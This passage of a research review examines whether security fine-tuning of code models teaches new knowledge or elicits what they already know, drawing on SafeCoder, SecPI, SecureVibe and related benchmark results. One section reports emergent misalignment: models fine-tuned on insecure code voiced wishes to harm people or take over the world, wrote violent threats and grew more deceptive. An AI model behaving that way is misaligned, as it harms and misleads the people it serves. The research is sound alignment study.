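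A fix may also introduce another flaw. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) used CodeQL to compare LoRA fine-tuning with three kinds of prompt. Fine-tuning was the most effective, but some fixes added new weaknesses, often through faulty input checks. A test for only the target weakness would miss these. Every method, including prompting alone, eliminated SQL injection in the tests, which suggests that the models already knew how to prevent it.

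The gap between the benchmarks comes partly from their different tasks, not only from how they judge security. He and colleagues tested SafeCoder on weaknesses from its training set, and it was much less effective on others. They also designed it for pretrained models and said it did not address instruction-tuned ones, but Wu and colleagues applied it to instruction-tuned models. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score on HumanEval+, a stricter version of HumanEval, fell from 79.9% to 62.1%. SafeCoder's ordinary coding examples may have been worse than those Qwen had already learned from. CodeLlama-7B, a weaker model, improved from 26.0% to 34.9%.

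Some methods produce gains that remain when the generated programs are run. Quan and colleagues' own method, SRCode, first trains a model to find and repair vulnerabilities. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which a teacher model identifies the tokens that make a program secure and gives each one extra reward. SafeCoder's masks single out security tokens in a similar way. On CWEval, the share of programs that were both working and secure rose from 28.9% to 38.5% for C and C++ and from 45.0% to 54.2% for Python. However, DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, wrote the repairs in the training data, so the gain may include knowledge that the smaller model lacked.

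*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve generated code and compared 66 techniques on the open model Gemma 4 31B. The techniques aimed at security reduced the number of warnings far more often than they raised the share of programs that were both working and secure. Kadam also compared the techniques with sampling several programs from the original model and picking the best, partly according to an analyser. With the same amount of computation, only 1 of the 66 techniques clearly beat sampling on the technique's main goal, about as many as chance would produce. In a separate comparison of ten techniques on four models, fine-tuning beat sampling only on the number of problems the analyser reported.

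This is good evidence for elicitation, because picking from a model's samples cannot add anything the model did not write. If training does no better, the original model could probably already produce outputs with the same benefits. But many of the 66 techniques have nothing to do with security or training, and a technique could teach a model something new without beating selection from samples on average.

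### Knowledge and code before and after training

The most direct test comes from KAUGE, which uses questions to measure a model's knowledge of secure coding rules separately from the code it writes. Patir and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with versions trained by SafeCoder and PurpCode. The SafeCoder version scored within 1 point of the original on all three sets of rules. The PurpCode version scored slightly lower on web security, at 93.7% compared with 95.5% for the original.

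Each version wrote one program for each of the 119 tasks in CWEval and the 392 in BaxBench. The table gives the percentages and the corresponding program counts.

| Version | Working, CWEval | Working and secure, CWEval | Working, BaxBench | Working and secure, BaxBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.9% (82) | 41.2% (49) | 12.8% (50) | 3.8% (15) |
| SafeCoder | 65.5% (78) | 40.3% (48) | 17.1% (67) | 8.4% (33) |
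| PurpCode | 51.3% (61) | 30.3% (36) | 9.9% (39) | 4.6% (18) |

SafeCoder made almost no difference on CWEval, where the results differ by a single program. On BaxBench, it more than doubled the number of working, secure backends, from 15 to 33. Part of that gain came simply from more backends working. If the proportion of working backends that were secure had stayed at 30%, about 20 of the 67 working backends would have been secure. The other 13 reflect an improvement in security, as that proportion rose to 49%.

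PurpCode did worse than the original model on CWEval because fewer of its programs worked. Among the working programs, the share that were secure hardly changed, at 59.0% compared with the original's 59.8%. On BaxBench, PurpCode produced 18 working, secure backends and the original produced 15, a small difference that could easily be chance. This gain appears in the paper's table, although the text describes PurpCode as worse on both benchmarks. PurpCode's security training covered only Python, while CWEval uses five languages and BaxBench six, so these tests may understate what it can do.

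Patir and colleagues conclude that security training does not mainly improve a model's understanding of the rules, and that its effects are more likely to appear in the code the model writes. SafeCoder's results on BaxBench fit this conclusion well, since its knowledge score stayed the same while its code became more secure, as we would expect if the training elicited knowledge the model already had. The SafeCoder version still made familiar mistakes. It wrote the program described earlier that checked a header for valid UTF-8 but not for line breaks.

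However, the questions could have missed new knowledge. The original model already scored close to the maximum on the web rules, so it had almost no room to improve. It had more room on the C and C++ rules, and SafeCoder didn't raise that score either, but BaxBench has no tasks in those languages. An unchanged average could also hide gains on some rules offset by losses on others.

The questions also test general rules, whereas SafeCoder trains on specific pieces of code. A model can know that it should not trust an uploaded file without knowing about the `safe_load` function in Python's YAML library. If fine-tuning taught it that function, its programs would become more secure, but its answers to the questions would stay the same. Multiple-choice questions about principles are therefore a poor way to detect whether a model has learned such idioms, as programmers call standard ways of writing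 something.

Two simple measurements would help show whether SafeCoder's training taught the model secure code or only made it more likely to write what it already knew. The first is SafeCoder's loss on the original model, before training. If that model already gives `safe_load` a probability of 10% in the right place, it knows the idiom well enough to write it in ordinary sampling. If the probability is one in a million, training may have taught it. The second is to sample each BaxBench task many times from the original model and see whether it ever writes the backends that only the SafeCoder version got right. Patir and colleagues drew only one sample per task, which is too few to tell.

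None of the training experiments in this section controlled what the pretraining data contained about security. Researchers could do this by adapting the filtering that O'Brien and colleagues used for biology. They would pretrain one model on code that includes parameterised queries and another on code that doesn't, then give both the same security fine-tuning. If the second model learned to write these queries as quickly as the first, fine-tuning could evidently teach them by itself.

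### Training a model to consider security unprompted

Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, make it easier to see what training changes. In *SecPI*, Wang, Mündler and colleagues (2026) noticed that these models can often avoid vulnerabilities when told to but seldom consider them otherwise. They selected 1,327 programming tasks that could involve a security weakness and had DeepSeek-R1 solve each one, with instructions to list the CWEs that might apply, write the code, and then revise it to prevent them. They fine-tuned other models on the reasoning and the code but left out these instructions, so that the models would learn to reason this way by default.

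The next table shows the share of programs on CWEval that are both working and secure. The middle column shows the untrained models' results with a similar security prompt. The "D" models had already learned to reason by training on text that DeepSeek-R1 wrote.

| Model | Untrained, ordinary prompt | Untrained, security prompt | After SecPI, ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | 48.2% | 60.7% | 62.2% |
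| Qwen 32B-D | 46.9% | 48.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen 14B-D | 29.6% | 32.9% | 37.1% |
| Llama 70B-D | 40.8% | 46.7% | 49.2% |

For QwQ 32B, the prompt alone produced 12.5 of the 14 points of improvement, so the model was capable of nearly all of it before training. For Qwen 32B-D, the prompt produced only about 1 of 7 points. A better prompt might have produced more, but the model could also have learned the rest from DeepSeek-R1.

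To test whether security fine-tuning adds knowledge, Wang and colleagues varied which model wrote the training examples. If a model improves as much from training on its own reasoning as from training on DeepSeek-R1's, it probably needed no new knowledge.

| Model trained | Author of the examples | Working and secure | Secure among working programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | No training | 48.2% | 57.5% |
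| | QwQ 32B itself | 56.8% | 74.9% |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | 62.2% | 87.5% |
| Qwen 32B-D | No training | 46.9% | 63.4% |
| | Qwen 32B-D itself | 47.6% | 78.6% |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | 54.1% | 85.2% |

As the last column shows, each model's own examples produced more than half the security gain that DeepSeek-R1's examples did. QwQ 32B gained 17 points from its own examples and 30 from DeepSeek-R1's, while Qwen 32B-D gained 15 and 22. The gain from a model's own examples is elicitation, since no stronger model contributed to it. With its own examples, though, Qwen 32B-D's overall result barely changed, because its code became more secure but worked less often. The two percentages imply that its share of working programs fell from about 74% to 61%. Even with DeepSeek-R1's examples, QwQ 32B's share of working programs fell from about 84% to 71%.

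DeepSeek-R1's examples may have been better because they contained defences that the smaller models didn't know, or only because the analysis was more thorough and the code more reliable. The models' reasoning gives some support to both explanations. Before training, QwQ 32B used any security-related word in 45.5% of its reasoning on CWEval, and terms specific to the relevant weakness in 14.5%. The security prompt raised these figures to 99.8% and 39.5%, and training on DeepSeek-R1's examples raised them to 100% and 51.8%. The prompt was enough to make the model's reasoning mention security almost every time, but the trained model's reasoning mentioned the relevant weakness more often.

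Two further experiments suggest that the habit of looking for weaknesses matters more than the specific remedies. In the first, Wang and colleagues told DeepSeek-R1 which weaknesses each task involved. Naming the weakness had helped untrained models more than any other prompt, but it produced worse training examples. DeepSeek-R1 tended to treat the named weaknesses as part of the task and skip the analysis that would have found them, so the trained model had less chance to learn it.

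In the second, they kept the original security prompt but replaced the tasks with practical programming problems that had no obvious security risk. QwQ 32B's share of secure programs among those that worked rose by 25.9 percentage points, compared with 30.0 for the security-related tasks. These examples contained much less about how to prevent particular weaknesses, so many of the defences the model used must have come from earlier training. The share of programs that both worked and were secure rose by only 7.6 points, compared with 14.0. With short, self-contained competition problems, security among working programs rose by 7.5 points, but the share that both worked and were secure fell by 2.3.

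## How far learned secure coding extends and whether it lasts

Suppose security fine-tuning teaches a model to write parameterised queries, and a user then asks it for code that handles file uploads. If the training made the model generally more likely to apply security rules it already knew, the upload code should also become more secure. If it taught separate idioms, the model should improve only on the weaknesses covered in the training data.

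If fine-tuning makes a model better at avoiding a weakness that the training examples did not cover, that is evidence of elicitation, because the model probably already knew the defence. A lack of improvement is harder to interpret, because the training may have taught new idioms, or it may have made the model use several defences it already knew without affecting the others.

### SafeCoder on untrained weaknesses

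He et al. tested four models on 15 Python scenarios covering ten weaknesses absent from SafeCoder's training data, such as storing a password in a cookie. The table compares ordinary instruction tuning with tuning that included SafeCoder's security fixes. Each figure is the share of programs that CodeQL classified as secure.

| Model | Trained weaknesses | Untrained weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1B | 62.9% → 92.1% | 61.4% → 57.4% |
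| CodeLlama-7B | 66.6% → 91.2% | 49.3% → 50.4% |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 69.9% → 90.9% | 63.3% → 62.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.1% → 89.6% | 57.7% → 67.4% |

The average gain was about 25 percentage points on trained weaknesses and under 2 points on untrained ones. Mistral-7B gained more on the untrained weaknesses, but its gain could come from one or two scenarios. There are only 15 scenarios, so a single one that goes from never secure to always secure adds 6.7 points.

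Training a model to avoid a weakness in one language did not reliably help it avoid the same weakness in another. In a separate experiment, He and colleagues trained StarCoder-1B on only the older part of the security data, which covers nine weaknesses in C/C++ and Python. They then tested it on some of the same weaknesses in other languages. Each row of this table covers one test scenario.

| Weakness | Test language | Ordinary tuning | With C/C++ and Python fixes |
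|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | JavaScript | 0% | 100% |
| | Ruby | 0% | 0% |
| | Java | 0% | 0% |
| Command injection (CWE-78) | JavaScript | 0% | 5% |
| | Ruby | 0% | 96% |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | JavaScript | 0% | 1% |
| | Go | 0% | 58% |
| | Java | 16% | 92% |

If StarCoder-1B had learned to treat file paths as untrusted in general, it should have improved on path traversal in all three languages, but it improved only in JavaScript. The security examples contained no JavaScript, and the pretrained model had written no secure program for the JavaScript scenario in about 100 attempts. If CodeQL classified the programs correctly, the model had probably learned a suitable JavaScript idiom during pretraining that did not appear in those attempts.

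More security data sometimes made the code less secure. StarCoder-1B always avoided SQL injection in the Go scenario after training on the older data, but only 5% of the time after training on the full set, which added eight Go examples of that weakness. The full set also contained 23 Python fixes for weak cryptography, yet in one password-hashing scenario the share of secure programs was 97% after ordinary tuning and 3% with SafeCoder. Each result comes from a single scenario, but a general disposition to write secure code would not produce such reversals.

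### Covering more weaknesses

If a model has to learn each idiom separately, the obvious remedy is to teach it more of them. For *Secure-Instruct*, Li, Rabbi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write training examples from MITRE's descriptions of 44 weaknesses. They kept only code that passed checks by the static analysers CodeQL and SonarQube. This gave them 15,600 secure programs, compared with the few hundred fixes that He and colleagues had found on GitHub.

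Secure-Instruct's broader data worked better than SafeCoder's. On 93 scenarios judged by CodeQL, the pretrained CodeLlama-7B wrote secure code 47.6% of the time, compared with 60.6% for SafeCoder's version and 69.8% for Secure-Instruct's. On CWEval, the pretrained model wrote code that was both working and secure 8.9% of the time, compared with 7.1% for SafeCoder's version and 22.9% for Secure-Instruct's. Mistral-7B improved from 12.5% to 18.3%, but the other two models, CodeGen2-7B and StarCoder-1B, barely improved.

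These results don't test untrained weaknesses, because the 93 scenarios cover 44 weaknesses that are apparently the same 44 covered by the training examples. They don't isolate elicitation either, since two much stronger models wrote those examples. CodeLlama-7B's general programming ability also improved, with its HumanEval score rising from 25.5% to 35.6%, and this probably accounts for part of its improvement on CWEval.

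One comparison bears more directly on transfer. Li and colleagues also made a set of 856 vulnerable programs with their corrected versions, covering only 25 weaknesses. They compared it with 865 programs sampled from the larger set, which covered all 44. The two did about equally well on the 93 scenarios:

| Model | 856 pairs, 25 weaknesses | 865 programs, 44 weaknesses | 15,600 programs, 44 weaknesses |
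|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 64.4% | 61.9% | 69.8% |
| CodeGen2-7B | 49.0% | 49.1% | 57.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 61.3% | 62.0% | 66.4% |
| StarCoder-1B | 63.4% | 66.2% | 67.5% |

The set with 44 weaknesses had no clear advantage over the narrower set, which is only weak evidence of transfer. If every idiom needed its own examples, the broader set should have done clearly better. But the narrower set had about 22 examples for each combination of weakness and language, twice as many as the broader one, and it showed the models what to avoid as well as what to write. These advantages may have made up for its narrower coverage.

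### Teaching an agent to look for threats

Another approach is to teach the model how to find out what could go wrong. *SecureVibe*, from September 2026, does this with Qwen 3.5 35B, running it as an agent that can read a project's files, edit them and run commands. The supervised stage uses 1,648 records of a larger model, MiniMax M2.7, completing four kinds of task:

- Coding from an ordinary request that doesn't mention a particular weakness.
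- Coding from a request that names the weakness to avoid.
- Planning, in which the model reads a description of a feature and picks out the weaknesses it could introduce.
- Testing, in which the model writes a security test that the vulnerable version of a program fails and the secure version passes.

Only 205 of the records are for planning or testing, but they seem to help. On AutoBaxBench, a set of tasks modelled on BaxBench, 18.5% of the original model's backends were working and secure. Training on a set of almost the same size without these records raised the share to 24.1%, and training with them raised it to 32.2%. On PatchEval-Gen, where the agent adds features to existing projects, neither set improved on the original model's 13.3%.

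The researchers then continued training in one of two ways. The first was reinforcement learning with GRPO. An attempt scored 1 if it passed both functional and security tests, 0.5 if it passed only the functional ones and −0.5 if it didn't work. Attempts with no usable code scored lower still. Since GRPO depends on differences between scores, the model can learn about security only from tasks it sometimes solves securely. About 30% of its attempts on AutoBaxBench passed both kinds of test, compared with 15% on PatchEval-Gen.

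The alternative is a form of self-distillation that works even when the model never succeeds. One copy of the model, the student, sees the ordinary request $x$ and writes a solution $\hat y$. Another copy, the teacher, sees the same request with security hints added, $\tilde x$. At each token, training moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's by reducing

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{\hat y}\left[\sum_t D\Big(\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde x,\hat y_{<t})\,\Big\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x,\hat y_{<t})\Big)\right]$$

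Here $\pi$ gives the model's next-token probabilities, and $D$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Suppose the student is about to open a file that a user named. The teacher, which is given hints about path traversal, might assign an 80% probability to starting a path check, while the student assigns 10%. Training raises the student's probability, making it more likely to write the check without a hint. In practice, the researchers combined this loss with the same rewards as in the other method.

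### SecureVibe on untrained weaknesses

The best tests of transfer are SusVibes and BaxBench, which the researchers kept out of training. They looked separately at the 78 SusVibes tasks and 140 BaxBench tasks that involve weaknesses whose CWE numbers were not in the training data. The table gives percentages and numbers of tasks.

| Tasks | Training | Working | Working and secure | Secure among working |
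|---|---|---|---|---|
| SusVibes (78) | None | 20.5% (16) | 7.7% (6) | 38% |
| | Supervised only | 30.8% (24) | 12.8% (10) | 42% |
| | Then reinforcement learning | 33.3% (26) | 15.4% (12) | 46% |
| | Then hints | 38.5% (30) | 19.2% (15) | 50% |
| BaxBench (140) | None | 31.4% (44) | 10.7% (15) | 34% |
| | Supervised only | 33.6% (47) | 13.6% (19) | 40% |
| | Then reinforcement learning | 39.3% (55) | 17.9% (25) | 45% |
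| | Then hints | 40.0% (56) | 13.6% (19) | 34% |

The largest gains are 11.5 points on SusVibes, from training with hints, and 7.1 points on BaxBench, from reinforcement learning. Both look much better than SafeCoder's, but some of the improvement comes from more of the code working. After training with hints, the model solved nine more SusVibes tasks securely, but it would have solved about five more even if the proportion of working solutions that were secure had stayed at 38%. By the same estimate, about four of the ten additional BaxBench successes from reinforcement learning came from more of the code working and about six from better security. The whole BaxBench gain from training with hints came, by this estimate, from more of the code working.

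A weakness with a new CWE number can also closely resemble one in the training data. The three BaxBench weaknesses absent from that data are log injection, server resource exhaustion and unsafe file uploads. Uploads raise many of the same issues as path traversal, which was in the training data. The hints for path traversal were especially detailed and covered file names and extensions. Hint-guided training did better than reinforcement learning on both path traversal and unsafe uploads. Some of the transfer may therefore come from closely related training examples.

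The hints are also evidence that this training doesn't only elicit what the model already knew. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote them after seeing the task's security tests, and the version used in training described specific attack inputs and the correct response to them. Hints that only named the weakness barely helped. In the BRACE experiments, names alone had produced most of the improvement, but those tasks were much smaller. *SecureVibe* concludes that the hard part is working out how a known type of weakness could be exploited in the code at hand. If a model needs to be told the attack, it is missing some relevant information.

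However, the hints could not have supplied defences against weaknesses unrelated to the trained ones. For those, the model probably combined a way of working it had learned in training, such as imagining an attack and testing for it, with defences it already knew. In SecPI, training on ordinary programming problems also made working code more secure.

The evidence suggests that a model has to recognise the particular threat, though, and that a general inclination to work on security is not enough. In 166 working SusVibes solutions by GPT-5.6 Sol, writing a defence against the actual vulnerability correlated with passing the security test at 0.47, while writing any kind of defence correlated at −0.12, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Testing for the actual vulnerability correlated at 0.20, and security testing of any kind at −0.19. The model may do more security work on harder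 tasks and also fail them more often, so the negative correlations don't show that the extra work did harm.

It is tempting to put the difference between SafeCoder and SecureVibe down to model size, since SafeCoder's models had 1 to 7 billion parameters. But Qwen 3.5 35B uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, and much else was different:

| | SafeCoder | SecureVibe |
|---|---|---|
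| Starting point | Pretrained models | A model with extensive post-training |
| Task | Complete a function in one pass | Build or change a project, with tools |
| Training examples | Corrected functions from GitHub | Records of a larger model planning, coding and testing |
| Further training | None | Rewards or hints for the model's own attempts |
| Test of transfer | 15 scenarios, static analysis | 218 tasks, functional and security tests |
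| Compared with | Ordinary instruction tuning | No additional training |

The last row favours SecureVibe because its gains include whatever the model learned about programming in general. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, rose from 60.9% to 65.0% after the supervised stage. SafeCoder was compared with models that had the same ordinary training, so any difference came from the security data.

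### What training on comments does to code

Developers often fine-tune a model again for some other purpose, so it matters whether secure coding survives unrelated training. In *SoK: Understanding (New) Security Issues Across AI4Code Use Cases*, Qilong Wu, Taoran Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on 2,000 online comments that contained no code. They trained some versions on harmless comments and others on hostile ones, using nearly the same amount of text for each.

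Qilong Wu and colleagues then had the models solve HumanEval's programming problems and added up the warnings from two analysers, Bandit and Pylint. Llama's combined rate was 14.4% before the training, 15–16% after harmless comments and 18–20% after hostile ones. Qwen's was 10.0% before, 10–18% after harmless comments and 12–19% after hostile ones. The average relative increase was 16% with harmless comments and 34% with hostile ones. They conclude that training on text other than code makes a model's programs less secure but equally functional.

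The evidence for this is weak. Bandit looks for security problems, but most of Llama's additional warnings came from Pylint, which mainly checks general code quality. HumanEval consists of small puzzles that rarely involve security. The claim about working code is only roughly true, since Llama's pass@1 fell in three of five runs, from 48.5% to as low as 41.6%. Qwen solved only 15.9% of the problems even before the training, although the much smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had solved most of them in the linear-corrections experiments. Something in the set-up probably made most of the larger model's programs fail.

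Training on hostile comments gave a higher warning rate than training on harmless ones in all six comparisons with matched settings. Neither set contained code, so a lack of practice would have affected both versions of a model equally. The hostile tone may therefore have made the models more careless, which would be a change of disposition. But hostile comments may also be further from what the models normally write, in which case training on them would change the weights more and do more general damage.

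Nobody asked these models security questions before and after, so the experiment can't distinguish forgetting a rule from failing to apply it. Both models were also used as their developers released them, without security fine-tuning like SafeCoder's. To test whether such training lasts, researchers would have to fine-tune a SafeCoder or SecureVibe model on unrelated text and repeat the exploit tests. If the security gains disappeared but a reminder about security restored them, the knowledge would still be there, as with the wrappers in the letter-counting experiments.

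### When insecure code changes other behaviour

Training on insecure code can affect behaviour unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on insecure code, sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. They called this emergent misalignment. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models.

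Researchers fine-tuned one version of each model they tested on 5,400 examples of insecure code and another on secure code. Both versions then completed 240 neutral sentences on subjects such as power, violence and honesty, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions. For a sentence that began with a friend's betrayal, the version of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code wrote about threatening the friend with a gun.

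For GPT-4o, the effect varied widely between tests. Higher scores are better in every row.

| Test | Before fine-tuning | Secure code | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence completions | 91.8% | 90.4% | 77.0% |
| Deception | 51.4% | 50.0% | 26.9% |
| TruthfulQA | 75.5% | 83.0% | 63.5% |
| Refusal of harmful requests | 99.0% | 99.0% | 98.1% |

The programs in the training data could not have taught the model to write death threats, so it must already have been able to write them. The training made it more likely to do so. This makes emergent misalignment a strong example of fine-tuning that changes what a model tends to do and leaves its knowledge much as it was. But the training changed only some of the model's behavior, since GPT-4o still refused almost every harmful request.

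Training GPT-4o on secure code raised its score on TruthfulQA but made almost no difference to its sentence completions or its score on deception, so the effect was not equal and opposite to that of insecure code. Emergent misalignment shows that training on code can alter a model's general disposition. This makes it more plausible that security fine-tuning could do so too, but it doesn't show that SafeCoder or SecureVibe did.

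### The link with model size

Emergent misalignment was uncommon among the open models. Schreiber and Goldstein trained nearly all of them twice, with different random seeds. Only DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion parameters, and Qwen3-235B became significantly more misaligned both times. Three others did so once. Across all 13 models, the size of the effect correlated with the number of parameters at 0.67.

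Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that this correlation could come mainly from DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o, or from differences between model families. They used an outside estimate of 200 billion parameters for GPT-4o because OpenAI has not published the model's size. Size can't be the only factor, because the pretrained version of DeepSeek-V3.1 is just as large but showed about half the effect. Only one of that version's two runs was significant.

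The subject of the training also matters. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them, including the small ones, became more misaligned on the sentence completions. The correlation with size was even stronger, at 0.90. Bad medical advice is much closer than insecure code to questions about harming people. Even small models seem to extend what they learn to related subjects, while only some very large ones extend it from code to violence. The weaknesses in SecureVibe's transfer are much more closely related to each other than code is to violence, so that transfer may not require a very large model.

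### Overtraining and other explanations

Schreiber and Goldstein argue that emergent misalignment results from training for too long. They saved copies of the models during training and looked for the last one that was not significantly more misaligned than its counterpart trained on secure code. On average, these copies had already learned 93% of the insecure-code task. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 reached this level after 8 of 40 steps, and its alignment score then fell sharply. They could not access intermediate copies of GPT-4o, but training it with a much lower learning rate removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept almost all of the task performance.

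If a model can learn to write insecure code before its other behaviour changes, the two are at least partly separate. This fits the idea that fine-tuning first teaches a narrow habit and later affects a more general disposition. However, the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that nothing had changed. In two other runs, TruthfulQA scores fell almost as soon as training began, before the models had learned much of the task.

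Another possibility is that fine-tuning on insecure code weakens the effects of earlier post-training. Schreiber and Goldstein cite Giordani and colleagues, who found that the activations of misaligned models resemble those of pretrained ones. Weakened post-training can't be the whole explanation, because two pretrained models without such post-training also became significantly more misaligned, in one run each. The models may instead have learned a broader trait, such as willingness to deceive. Supplying insecure code without a warning is a kind of deception, and GPT-4o's largest decline was on the deception test.

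A few examples of insecure code in a prompt don't seem to have the same effect as training on it. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, Afonin and colleagues found that examples of bad medical advice in a prompt could cause emergent misalignment but examples of insecure code could not. Insecure examples may not even make the code a model writes much less secure. Qilong Wu and colleagues showed six models either a vulnerable C or C++ function or its corrected version and asked for a different function in the same style. The new code had the vulnerable function's weakness 48.7% of the time when the models had seen the vulnerable version and 45.4% when they had seen the corrected one, and the difference was not significant for any model.

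But prompts can bring out a tendency that training has already created. Schreiber and Goldstein tried adversarial prompts on two models whose training they had stopped early enough to avoid measurable misalignment. DeepSeek-V3.1 behaved about as well as its version trained on secure code, but Qwen3-235B behaved much like its fully trained, misaligned version. Training had apparently begun to change Qwen3-235B's disposition before ordinary tests could detect it.

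## What limits the secure coding that small models can learn

Models with a few billion parameters can run on a laptop, so a company can use them cheaply and keep its code in-house. Such a model may write insecure code because it lacks capacity. "Capacity" can mean how much information the weights can store, how much computation the model does for each answer, or how many parameters fine-tuning can change, and each limit has a different remedy. A model that can't store the rules needs more parameters or somewhere to look the rules up. One that does too little computation may only need to reason for longer, and one with too few trainable parameters needs a different training method.

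### How much the weights can store

Researchers can measure how much a model can store by training it on text that contains a known amount of information. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used invented biographies and found that models could store about 2 bits of factual information per parameter if training repeated each fact about 1,000 times. With 100 repetitions, they stored about half as much. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, used random strings, which a model can only memorize, and found a limit of about 3.6 bits per parameter.

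Even at 2 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters can hold a lot:

$$10^9\times 2\ \text{bits}=2\times10^9\ \text{bits}=250\ \text{megabytes}$$

The 456 secure coding rules behind KAUGE's questions would take up less than 1 megabyte if each came with 2,000 characters of explanation. Examples would take up more. If the model had to memorise 20 programs for every rule in each of six languages, and each program had 367 tokens, the average in the data that He and colleagues collected from GitHub for SafeCoder, it would have to store about 20 million tokens. At 16 bits per token, enough to identify any token in a vocabulary of 65,536, the programs would take up about 40 megabytes, or a sixth of the model's storage. Real code is predictable, so the model would need much less.

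A billion-parameter model therefore has room for the rules and plenty of examples, but it may not have learned them. The same weights also have to hold English, the syntax of several programming languages and whatever else the model learns from its pretraining data. The model may never learn a rule that appears only a few times in that data, however much room it has. Secure coding also requires it to learn each library's safe functions, such as `safe_load`, in addition to the general rules.

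### How much computation goes into an answer

For every token it processes, a language model does roughly two arithmetic operations for each parameter it uses, or about 2 billion operations for a model with one billion parameters and 14 billion for one with seven billion. It also has a fixed number of layers, so to reason through more steps it has to write out intermediate results and read them back, as reasoning models do before they answer. The number of parameters a model stores can vary separately from the computation it does per token. The *SecureVibe* model, for example, uses only a small part of its 35 billion parameters for each token.

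Some defences need almost no computation. A model that knows the rule for RSA keys only has to write 2048 instead of 1024. Preventing an injection attack can take more, because the model may have to work out that a value came from a user several functions earlier. Veracode, which sells tools for finding and fixing flaws in code, attributes some failures in its tests to weak reasoning of this kind. Fadilpašić reports that Veracode's October 2026 results improved mainly on cross-site scripting, which models can often prevent by recognising a pattern. They did not improve on log injection (CWE-117), in which an attacker uses line breaks to add false entries to a program's log. Veracode says this is because preventing log injection requires tracing data across several functions.

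In Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), reasoning models passed 56% of the security tests, compared with 51% for other models. Their extra computation may explain the difference, but reasoning models also tend to be newer and trained differently.

Data flow is probably not the main problem with log injection, however. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* tested 32 models on CWEval, where each task is a single function, and most of their working programs were still vulnerable to log injection. The Python programs that the researchers inspected put the message straight into the log entry without removing line breaks, so there was hardly any data flow to trace. The models apparently did not account for what a line break could do, and large models made this mistake as well as small ones.

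### How many parameters fine-tuning can change

LoRA limits how much of a model fine-tuning can change. It freezes a weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product it adds to $W$:

$$W'=W+BA$$

The rank $r$ is the number of columns in $B$ and the number of rows in $A$, so there are $r(d+k)$ trainable parameters. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, rank 16 gives 131,072 trainable parameters, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in the original matrix.

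He and colleagues used rank 16 for their 7-billion-parameter models, which was probably ample by a rough calculation. About 9% of the tokens in their GitHub programs, or 33 per program, were in the changed code. If the same is true of all 1,268 training pairs, the secure versions contain about 42,000 such tokens, which would take up about 84 kilobytes at 16 bits each. An adapter that covered just two matrices of this size in each of 32 layers would have 8.4 million parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, it could hold about 2 megabytes, some 25 times as much. This assumes that an adapter stores information as efficiently as ordinary weights do, but even at a tenth of that efficiency it would have enough room.

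Experiments give less precise evidence. After SafeCoder training, the 7-billion-parameter models wrote secure code about as often as smaller, fully fine-tuned models, but the two groups differed in both size and training method. GoodVibe compared training methods on the same models, and LoRA matched full fine-tuning on C++ but was 11 points behind on Java. A low rank may therefore reduce performance on some tasks, but it is unlikely to be what stops a model from learning a few hundred fixes.

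### What small models learn from examples

SafeCoder shows no clear disadvantage for small models on the weaknesses its training covers. The next table gives the share of programs that CodeQL classified as secure after training and the share of HumanEval's programming problems that each model solved on the first attempt.

| Model | Parameters | Weights trained | Secure | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
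| StarCoder-1B | 1 billion | All | 92.1% | 19.4% |
| Phi-2 | 2.7 billion | All | 90.9% | 46.1% |
| StarCoder-3B | 3 billion | All | 93.0% | 28.0% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 7 billion | LoRA | 91.2% | 35.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | LoRA | 89.2% | 11.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 7 billion | LoRA | 89.6% | 33.7% |

The security rates are within 4 points of one another, while the HumanEval scores range from 12% to 46%. A model can evidently learn to avoid a particular weakness even if it is a poor programmer. But CodeQL did not check whether these programs worked, so we can learn little from the table about how often a small model writes code that is both secure and useful.

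The number of training examples seems to matter more than the size of the model. In a Java scenario that involved extracting a zip file, none of StarCoder-1B's valid programs were secure before SafeCoder training, and all of them were secure afterwards, so a billion parameters were enough to learn this defence. The training data included 15 Java examples of the weakness involved, path traversal. It had only one Java example of weak encryption, which may be why the model still never wrote an acceptable RSA key in Java. But Python and Go had three examples each and very different results, so the number of examples doesn't fully explain what the model learned.

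Small models can also use a defence that appears in the prompt. In *SecCoder*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2024) had a second model search a collection of secure programs for the one most similar to the task and add it to the prompt. They tested this on three sizes of CodeGen without further training, again using CodeQL.

| CodeGen | No example | Random secure example | Most similar secure example |
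|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million parameters | 58.2% | 67.4% | 75.3% |
| 2.7 billion | 59.3% | 58.8% | 72.8% |
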